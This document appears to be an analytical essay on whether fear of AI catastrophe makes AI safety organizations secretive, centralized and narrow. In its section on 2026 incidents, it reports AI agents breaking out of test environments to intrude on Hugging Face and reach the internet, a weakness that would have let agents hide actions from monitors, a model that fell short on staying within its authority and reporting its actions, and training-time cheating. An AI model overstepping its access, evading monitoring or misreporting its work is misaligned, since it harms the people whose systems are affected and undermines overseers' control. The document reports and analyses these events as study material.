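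Some of the team's isolation had causes other than secrecy. Kwa and Gillen agreed that the team sometimes neglected existing research, which its members could have read without revealing anything, though Gillen added that he had also wasted time on irrelevant papers. Barnett described a feeling that almost everyone outside the team was working from confused concepts. A group that believes this has little reason to read outsiders' work, so it takes in less information whether or not the belief is correct. The belief could come from intellectual confidence as easily as from fear.

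MIRI as a whole did respond to outside information. It changed its strategy in 2023 partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some staff had expected, and partly because the public and policymakers took its warnings more seriously than it had predicted. But both developments were hard to miss, and a better test of its openness would be whether it noticed less obvious evidence against its views.

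Conjecture also sought outside opinions. In its policy, it credited reviewers from several other groups and noted that they disagreed about some of the content or presentation. It also proposed consulting trusted outsiders before making private information public, but the four candidates it named, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all worked in the same small field, alignment. Secrecy policies tend to narrow consultation in this way, because the people who understand the subject and whom a company trusts with secrets are usually people it already knows.

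The best-known study of the wider community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined career advice and web forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that newcomers learn the community's ideas as they enter, then produce work that supports those ideas and attracts more newcomers. This is plausible, and it would limit the range of ideas even without secrecy. But every discipline trains its recruits in its own methods, and the study is an interpretation of one community, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields.

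Counting citations wouldn't settle this either. If 60% of the references in AI safety papers were to other AI safety papers, but the figure for a mathematical specialty of the same size and age were 70%, AI safety would not be unusually insular by this measure. Hiring and friendship need the same comparison, because people in any field of a few hundred will know each other, share former employers and review each other's work. Threat-rigidity also predicts a change over time, so a constant level of self-citation, however high, wouldn't support it.

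Members of the AI safety community have themselves called it insular, as in Transformer's article about the community's separate channels for sharing knowledge. When MIRI announced its new strategy, one commenter praised it for changing course, another doubted that staff hired for technical work could adapt, and a third asked how confident MIRI was that a research organization could make a difference in policy. Such exchanges show that members criticise each other in public, but leave open whether criticism from outside the community gets the same attention.

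### How to separate the explanations

The rival explanations of secrecy differ mainly in what they predict an organization will hide. For each one, the table gives a comparison that would help test it.

| Explanation | What people keep to themselves | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-rigidity | More of everything, as danger seems greater | The same kind of finding before and after an organization's forecasts become more alarming |
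| Information hazards | Findings that could help someone cause harm | Dangerous and harmless findings from the same team |
| Commercial secrecy | Findings that competitors could use | Similar findings at a company and a nonprofit |
| Legal advice | Criticism, disputes and admissions of fault | Contracts at software companies that don't warn of extinction |
| Security | Model files, code and details of defences | Rules before and after an attempted theft |
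| A small field | Nothing deliberately, but the same people keep meeting | Citations and hiring in other fields of similar size and age |

Secrecy can have several motives at once. A faster way to train AI is an information hazard, a trade secret and something a spy might steal, so a company's refusal to publish it reveals very little about its motives. Cases where those motives would lead to different decisions are more useful. Withholding a harmless discovery that would help competitors suggests commercial secrecy, while withholding a failed experiment that would help nobody but would embarrass the company suggests concern about its reputation. If an organization that used to discuss its failed experiments openly stopped doing so as its staff grew more alarmed, threat-rigidity would become a much better explanation.

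Biosecurity, which deals with dangerous pathogens, could be a useful comparison. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* criticizes biosecurity work within effective altruism, the movement that has supported much work on existential risk. It argues that even estimating the chance of human extinction from a pathogen can be hazardous, because people would have to discuss how it might happen. This makes it hard to decide how much effort the risk deserves. The essay also criticizes deference to senior people. Because that community both handles hazardous information and frames its work around existential risk, studying it alone can't separate the effects of the two. But laboratories outside it handle equally dangerous pathogens to prevent ordinary outbreaks. If they are just as secretive among colleagues and just as reluctant to consult outsiders, the reason is probably the pathogens rather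 than the fear of extinction.

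## Who decides when an AI laboratory faces an incident

Secrecy rules can stay in place for years, so it's hard to tell what prompted them. An emergency is a better test of whether threat constricts control, because any change should appear within days. Two sets of events at AI laboratories come close to Hermann's definition of a crisis: the struggle over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023, and a series of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

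### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who lost the chair and then resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

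The board lost control within days. It named one interim chief executive and then another. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the directors who had voted against him, D'Angelo.

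Very few people took part in the original decision to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. The review found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned the main people affected, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. It also found that they had not expected his removal to destabilize the company.

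The dismissal came before the crisis and did much to cause it, so the crisis cannot explain this apparent constriction of control. The directors also had an ordinary reason for secrecy, since a board can hardly consult its chief executive and his allies about a plan to dismiss him. Once the crisis began, control spread to employees and investors, who had no vote on the board but largely settled who would run the company.

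The episode fits different branches of the 1981 group model depending on the group. The directors thought the problem lay inside their own organization, and their board split and lost its authority, roughly as the model predicts for a group that blames its own side. The employees blamed the board, had good reason to think they could win, and united behind Altman. But they also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nobody measured at the time whom the employees blamed or what they expected.

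The episode provides little evidence about fear of AI catastrophe. WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

### Warnings that OpenAI's leaders missed

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software) accessed external computer systems without authorization while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them. The best-documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

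OpenAI had signs of trouble before the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed unauthorized activity by an agent in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI's technical report adds that on-call staff traced a security alert to one of the company's evaluations on 27 June and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the problem in early July, staff repaired the affected service, and cybersecurity evaluations restarted on 7 July. The intrusion followed within a week.

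OpenAI therefore used information poorly before its leaders felt much threat. One team knew something important that the people in charge of the response didn't, which can happen in any large company without a crisis. Threat-rigidity would be a better explanation if the leaders had stopped listening after they recognised the danger. Control was also fairly loose at this stage, since on-call staff could let a suspicious evaluation continue.

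Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. These few days came closest to a crisis in Hermann's sense because the threat was serious and time was short, but it is less clear whether they were a surprise. OpenAI had designed its test environments to prevent unauthorized access to the internet, so it knew that something like this could happen, and it already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. But it had not foreseen agents behaving in this way, and it acknowledged that such behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing incident categories.

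### How OpenAI halted and restarted work

OpenAI first responded by blocking the evaluation throughout the company on 20 July and stopping all training and use of the model mainly responsible by 25 July. Teams from across the company reported regularly to executive leadership.

The halt soon extended well beyond that model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its stated reasons were the intrusion and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

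A halt like this centralizes decisions even if nobody intends it to. Before the halt, a research team could presumably continue an approved experiment without asking again. Afterwards, OpenAI reviewed each piece of work individually to decide whether it could safely resume. A team that disagreed with the new requirements still had to meet them before resuming.

But OpenAI also spread the power to stop work among several teams. Under its new rules, the most serious alerts from its monitoring systems go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rules they would need to show that the alert was false.

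OpenAI said it would also clarify who could approve a restart, and it described the whole reform as centralizing its response to incidents. If more people can stop a run but only a few can restart it, only the authority to restart is centralized. A researcher who counted formal rules would conclude that control had tightened, but might conclude the opposite after counting the people able to halt an experiment.

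The 1981 model by Staw and colleagues also predicts that threatened organizations will economize, but OpenAI accepted long delays and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Like the newspapers Gilbert studied, OpenAI was short of time rather than money.

In September another research model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. During the pause, OpenAI had agents attack its own defences, and they found weaknesses it had not known about. In this case, tighter control gave staff time to look for new information.

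During the same pause, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain did not say who made the decision. One executive could have overruled the product teams, or everyone could have reached the same conclusion after seeing the test results.

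### What Anthropic did before and after its own incidents

Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the United States Congress, summarizes Anthropic's answers to earlier questions. The first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and reported three incidents on 30 July.

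Anthropic therefore learned from a competitor's failure instead of turning inwards. But it later acknowledged that its own pre-release checks had not alerted it to behaviour this serious, and it added tests for that behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some training tasks remained on hold pending manual review. Anthropic also asked every organization that tests unreleased models with weakened safeguards to follow a common set of practices.

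The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of an effort that began in early April, before the July incidents. The security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Researchers moved from training to security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before going back to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

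In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for a month. Reviewers could no longer keep up with the number of faulty tasks, so the company imposed a common specification and required teams to have their repaired tasks certified again. In February, it had discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating.

All this makes the August pauses harder to attribute to the shock of July. Anthropic had centralized decisions on a larger scale in the spring, before it knew that anything had gone wrong outside its own systems. It may have felt threatened then too, by the prospect of attackers stealing a powerful model, but the spring effort doesn't look like a hurried reaction to a surprise. By August, Anthropic had also practised stopping work to repair it, although its scaling policy, revised in February, no longer included the commitment to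 pause.

### Control and information moved in different directions

The table sorts the main actions by the three parts of a rigid response. "Fewer people" means that a smaller or more senior group took over decisions about whether work could go ahead, which is partly an inference from the companies' descriptions.

| Action | Who decides | Information from outside | New or habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
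| OpenAI halts work and clears it case by case | Fewer people | No direct effect | New, compared with early July |
| OpenAI tells teams to pause work if they can't rule out an alert | More people can stop work | No direct effect | New |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Departure from its release plan |
| OpenAI invites an outside investigation | No formal change | More, within limits | Probably new in this form |
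| Anthropic moves engineers to security (from April) | Fewer people | No direct effect | New, but earlier than the incidents |
| Anthropic pauses evaluations and some training | Fewer people | No direct effect | Similar to its steps in the spring |
| Anthropic sets rules for outside testers | Fewer people | No direct effect | New |
| Anthropic gives outside evaluators a place inside the company | No formal change | More | Extends an existing relationship |

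Both companies tightened control over their experiments and, within weeks, sought more information from outside. Under the 1981 model, threat should narrow both control and information, but these companies behaved more like the hypothetical hospital chief executive who consults widely and then decides everything herself.

The third part of the model fits OpenAI's behaviour better before the crisis than during it. In early July OpenAI repaired the fault and carried on, as software companies usually do after a security problem. After 20 July it gave up that routine, which was a considerable sacrifice, and it later restarted under new rules. The new rules make one possible reply from a supporter of the theory less convincing. The supporter could say, as with Anthropic's revised policy, that the real habit is releasing better models and that OpenAI returned to it as soon as it could.

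OpenAI blamed its own safeguards and procedures for the incident, which it said "should never have occurred", and seemed confident of fixing them. Under the group version of the 1981 model, control should loosen when members blame their own group, but here it mostly tightened. The model's prediction looked least convincing for this combination of self-blame and confidence. But a public apology may not match what executives believe in private, and the prediction describes small groups, not whole companies.

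### How much the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, to investigate the intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three investigators worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them over a thousand complete records of what agents had done. The company could remove any non-public information from their report except the terms of the work, but they could say whether it had removed anything important. They stated that it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

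The investigation covered the agents much better than the managers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June, but say they concentrated mostly on those seven days. The warning in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident were all out of scope. Readers still have to rely on OpenAI's account to learn who ignored a warning or whether anyone argued for stopping sooner.

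METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot and announced the results on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The findings are good evidence that outsiders gave OpenAI information it lacked, though the company still decided what to do with it.

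Anthropic has gone further. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can challenge redactions in public.

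Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, is in a tier that needs approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks went on.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could take back any authority the arrangement gives METR. That seems right, and it means Anthropic has shared information without giving up control. An evaluator that can't stop a training run can still tell managers about something they overlooked, and can tell the public if the managers ignore it.

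The essay's other objection matters more for restriction of information. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from Constellation, which also hosts people from AI laboratories. Evaluators from the same small field will understand the systems quickly, but they may share some of the company's assumptions. An aircraft accident investigator would know much less about AI but might ask more awkward questions about why an alert in June did not stop the work.

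### Reasons other than threat-rigidity

Both companies had reasons to be open that had little to do with how they think under threat. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by hiding its own role. Members of Congress were asking Anthropic questions. In September, both companies signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company that plans to sell shares also has reason to disclose a serious incident before investors hear about it from someone else. If these pressures explain why the companies invited outsiders in, an equally frightened company that nobody was watching might not have done so.

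The tighter control has an equally ordinary explanation. When an intruder may still be inside a computer network, even a calm company would sensibly start by disconnecting the affected systems and letting a small team decide when to reconnect them. OpenAI's less centralized arrangement in June, when on-call staff used their own judgement, worked badly.

Threat-rigidity would explain more if control had stayed tight after the danger passed, or had spread to decisions unrelated to security. Most of the pauses ended within weeks, which is evidence against control having stayed tight, although OpenAI's centralized incident process looks permanent. It is harder to check from outside whether control spread to other decisions. One sign would be that executives who took over approving risky experiments in July were also approving hiring plans and research papers by December.

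Nearly all the evidence about who decided comes from the companies. They describe which teams reported to executives and which rules changed, but not who objected or what alternatives they rejected. The most useful record would be a log of who asked to resume each piece of work, who refused, and whether anyone below the executives changed the outcome. METR's team at Anthropic could probably collect one. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed letting evaluators interview staff in private, which would help them find out whether staff had given warnings that never reached executives.

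## Whether AI safety research agendas have narrowed

Within days, the incidents of 2026 changed who could approve an experiment, but a field takes years to change what it studies. If fear of catastrophe makes AI safety organizations fall back on what they know best, their research should gradually cover fewer agendas (lines of work that share methods or aims), and the surviving agendas should be the familiar ones. A drop in the number of agendas would not be enough to show this, because a field that replaced ten old agendas with two new ones would have narrowed without falling back on what it knew.

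### How to measure narrowing

The simplest measure is the number of agendas, but it gives a lone researcher the same weight as a team of two hundred. A concentration index corrects this by squaring each agenda's share of the people or money and adding the results. If three agendas have 50%, 30% and 20% of the researchers, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Three equal agendas would give 0.33, and a single agenda would give 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized agendas that would be just as concentrated, which is about 2.6 in this example.

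Neither measure shows turnover. Two fields could both score 0.38 every year for a decade even if one kept the same three agendas and the other replaced all three. How often new agendas appear therefore matters too.

All these measures depend on where one agenda ends and the next begins. Counting the two larger agendas in the example as one raises the index from 0.38 to 0.68, even though no researcher has changed jobs.

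### What researchers work on

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts papers and blog posts from the year ending November 2025 into about 70 agendas. It counts 772 outputs, excluding a separate list for the AI companies. The table gives totals under the review's main headings.

| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (controlling models' behaviour, mostly without looking inside them) | 222 | 29% |
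| White-box safety (studying models' inner workings) | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and tend to do) | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent work (many AIs, or many people's values) | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to make AI safe | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction (systems designed to allow guarantees) | 13 | 2% |

The concentration index for these seven areas is 0.22, equivalent to an even split among four to five areas. Nearly four-fifths of the outputs fall in the top three areas, which mostly study existing models. For the individual agendas the index is only 0.024, equivalent to an even split among about 42, and the five largest account for a quarter of the outputs. The outputs therefore look fairly concentrated when grouped by area but diverse when grouped by agenda.

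Output counts are also a poor guide to how many people work in each area. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' behaviour that most large laboratories do, but lists only 18 outputs under the two headings for that work. Counting staff instead would probably make the field look much more concentrated.

The review leaves out misuse, policy and unpublished work, and it can list the same work under several agendas. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. One reader complained that a language model appeared to have made up the titles of three outputs under AE Studio's agenda, although the links were correct. Mistakes like this have little effect on the overall shares unless they are common.

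It's harder to tell whether the range of work has changed. The review's *Methodology* reports that it had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. But the 2025 search was more thorough, using software to collect more than 3,000 candidate links, whereas the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* spent about an hour on each entry. The 2025 review also estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. If outputs grew at that rate, 200 in 2023 would have become only 288 in 2025.

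The 2025 review has new sections on multi-agent work, better training data and the written rules that companies give their models. Some of this may be older work under new headings. Emergent misalignment is a clearer case of a new agenda. It is the finding that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can make it misbehave in many others. The review describes it as new and already lists 17 outputs on it.

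Another history of the field, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, lists 24 organizations founded in 2024, the most in any year, but only seven founded in 2025. Many of the 2024 groups had one to five people and specialized in an area such as AI security or monitoring a model's written reasoning. More thorough searching of recent years could explain part of the 2024 peak, but not the fall in 2025, since the search covered both years. Very small organizations may take a while to be noticed, so the 2025 figure could still rise.

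Rough estimates suggest that the field's staff also grew, from about 300 people in technical AI safety and 100 in policy and other non-technical work in 2022 to about 600 and 500 in 2025. These figures cover dedicated organizations, so they miss many people in universities and companies who do similar work under other names. They suggest that the field was spreading beyond technical research, although more policy groups don't necessarily mean more policy options, since the groups can all support the same policy.

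### Where the money comes from

Funding is much more concentrated than research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025. That was 72% of the roughly $566 million given by all listed funders with figures for that year. The concentration index was 0.54, compared with 0.5 if two funders had each given half.

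Manifund's expected figures for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion (54%) from Coefficient, and the index falls to 0.33. That fall is uncertain because Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI, and because another $250 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

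Having more funders also doesn't always mean having more independent donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two people who provide most of Coefficient's money, was due to pay $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Manifund warns that some money may appear in its table twice.

The table mostly omits what governments and AI companies spend. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and it counts $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute alone. But the itemized grants it found from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026 total about $335 million, which is less than Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025 alone. The *Genealogy* may therefore be missing too much private money to compare government funding with philanthropy.

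A single funder can support many agendas, so concentrated funding doesn't prove that research is narrow. There is some evidence that one part of Coefficient's programme was narrow. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis in which 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That share alone puts the index for those grants at no less than 0.46. But Coefficient's public database understates its giving on AI, according to Manifund, and one year's grants can't show a trend.

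Some organizations have reduced their dependence on a single funder. The research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters. The five are not entirely separate, because one of them, Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), helped found another, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with a $55 million grant in 2019.

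### The critics' case that the field is too narrow

Some critics think AI safety took up too few problems from the start. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) argued that the field's prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's dangers. Such an approach studies an AI system as part of the social systems around it (Lazar, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*). For a program that decides which hospital patients to treat first, a purely technical study might test whether small errors in the data change its decisions. A sociotechnical study would also examine whether nurses can overrule the program and who is responsible when it's wrong.

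*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes AI safety and AI ethics as largely separate lines of research. Safety researchers concentrate on highly capable AI, deception and existential risk, while ethics researchers study present harms such as the reproduction of social bias. If the two groups seldom learn from each other, each may overlook methods the other has.

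In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that discussion of AI safety has narrowed to existential risk, even though research in the field is broad. They think this framing may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt existential risk to resist safety measures altogether.

To show how broad AI safety research is, "AI Safety for Everyone" searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works added 117. The review kept 383 after removing papers that were too specialized or gave no clear safety motive.

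They sorted these papers by eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data that make a model unreliable. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included papers on existential risk. The largest group of methods was algorithms with practical tests, such as classifiers that still work when some of their training labels are wrong.

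The search terms partly determined this result. Machine-learning researchers have long used "robust" to describe methods that tolerate noisy data, so a search for the word will find many papers on those methods. Definitions also affect who seems to lead the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counts broadly, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of AI safety articles, though none of them is mainly an AI safety organization.

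Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong. Many of the organizations most worried about extinction publish their work as preprints or forum posts. The review is good evidence that people outside these organizations study a wide range of safety problems, but it can't show what the organizations themselves do. It also can't show that discussion has narrowed, because it didn't measure discussion.

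Defenders of the field can reply that a group trying to prevent one kind of disaster doesn't have to study every harm AI causes. Some go further and object to broadening the definition of AI safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it absurd to confuse existential risk with the question of whom an image generator depicts. Those two problems are easy to tell apart, but some concerns apply to both present harms and catastrophes, such as whether staff can overrule a dangerous system.

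The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in the outcomes the camps want, and proposes research that would extend AI safety, not replace it. Arb Research's list already includes some work of this kind, such as nine outputs on how to align AI with people whose values differ.

People who founded organizations to prevent human extinction chose their subject in advance, much as cancer researchers do, so the critics' complaint isn't evidence for threat-rigidity, even if it is right.

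### MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI looks like the best counterexample to the prediction of rigidity. In 2024, as it grew more pessimistic about alignment, it put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it had done for years. In Gilbert's terms, it showed neither resource rigidity nor routine rigidity, since it changed both what it spent money on and what its staff did.

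According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, MIRI moved from public outreach to mathematical research in 2013. A supporter of the theory could therefore argue that its return to outreach was a well-learned response. But eleven years is a long time in a small organization, and drafting an international agreement to halt AI development takes different skills from explaining AI risk to the public. I would be surprised if many of the people doing the new work had learned it at MIRI before 2013.

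Whether the change also narrowed MIRI's work to one plan depends on how its activities are counted. MIRI's plans for 2026 include $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Counted as two activities, these give an index of 0.51, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two activities. But if both serve the single aim of persuading governments to halt the most advanced AI development, the index is 1.

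An organization can also narrow while making its field more diverse. If ten organizations all do technical research and one switches entirely to policy, the index for the field falls from 1 to 0.82, even though the one that switched is no more varied than before. MIRI's decision added to policy work but took people away from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, which few other groups pursued.

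An alarmed organization can change its strategy flexibly or rigidly, and the new strategy alone doesn't show which. A flexible organization would have compared several strategies, listened to objections and decided what evidence would make it change course again. MIRI showed modest signs of flexibility when it published a staff member's objection and kept a small amount of alignment research. A record of the other strategies it considered and why it rejected them would be stronger evidence.

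### Other reasons for the shift to existing models

The field's largest change has been a shift from philosophy and mathematics to experiments on working AI systems. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, foundations and strategy fall from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. The early figure is based on only nine events, and the percentages measure events rather than the amount of work, but the trend is consistent with theory's small share of Arb Research's list.

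The field moved away from its oldest methods as its members grew more alarmed. This could still be consistent with threat-rigidity, because many newcomers trained in machine learning, and experimenting on models is their best-learned response. The field's methods could therefore change even if each researcher relies on familiar ones. Only a study that followed the same researchers over time could detect that kind of rigidity.

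The shift is probably most simply explained by the availability of better models. Researchers couldn't test chatbots for deception until capable chatbots existed. The *Genealogy* finds that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Papers on the inner workings of models rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. By 2025, reinforcement learning from human feedback was standard practice among developers in general, including many with no particular fear of extinction, which suggests that fear isn't needed to explain the shift.

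A maturing field also drops what hasn't worked. MIRI's most promising undisclosed project had largely failed by 2020, four years before MIRI changed its strategy. Other agendas stop appearing separately because they succeed. The *Genealogy* records no separate event after 2017 for reward modelling, the attempt to learn what people want from their judgements, but the training method just described still uses the idea. A shrinking list of agendas could therefore be a sign of learning.

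Some research directions lose support for reasons other than failure. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024 after the team's leaders left, which was too soon to judge a four-year programme. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, lost its main institutional backer. A dispute within one company could have this effect whether or not anyone there felt threatened by AI.

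Short timelines can lead people to drop slow research without making them less open-minded. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists mid-2027 as one company's stated date for fully automating AI research. A researcher who believes such a date has little reason to start a ten-year project. The table compares two hypothetical projects that help only if they finish before AI becomes too powerful to control.

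| | Two-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working, given enough time | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of enough time, on an earlier forecast | 80% | 30% |
| Overall chance on that forecast | 8% | 9% |
| Chance of enough time, on a later forecast | 60% | 10% |
| Overall chance on that forecast | 6% | 3% |

The slow project is slightly better on the earlier forecast, but the quick project is twice as good on the later one, so a calm person would switch. Short timelines should move organizations toward quick work even when it is unfamiliar, whereas threat-rigidity should keep them on familiar work even when it is slow. MIRI gave up slow work that it knew well, which fits short timelines better.

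Reasoning about timelines can still produce too narrow a field. If every researcher makes the same calculation and the forecast is wrong, nobody will be working on the slow projects. A funder could correct this by paying some people to work as if there is plenty of time, which is easier when the field has several funders with different forecasts.

Dependence on a few funders could narrow research even if no researcher feels afraid. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's 2026 call for founders of new AI safety organizations, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million but automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A founder who mainly wants to study bias in hiring software will either apply elsewhere or describe her work differently. The call also lists projects Coefficient wants to fund, so it may create new organizations while making them more alike.

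The *Genealogy* offers some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. It finds that money and research attention rarely coincide, and that interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) received far more attention than one would expect from its roughly $1 million in recorded grants. But Anthropic and other companies fund much interpretability work themselves, which wouldn't appear as grants.

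Threat may also narrow research through funding. If one large funder became alarmed and favoured a few familiar approaches, many organizations that were not alarmed themselves might narrow their work to win its grants. Researchers could test for this by comparing organizations that use the same models and share the same forecasts but have different funders. If only those that depend on the alarmed funder dropped their slower or more unusual projects, researchers would then need to look for rigidity in the funder's decisions.
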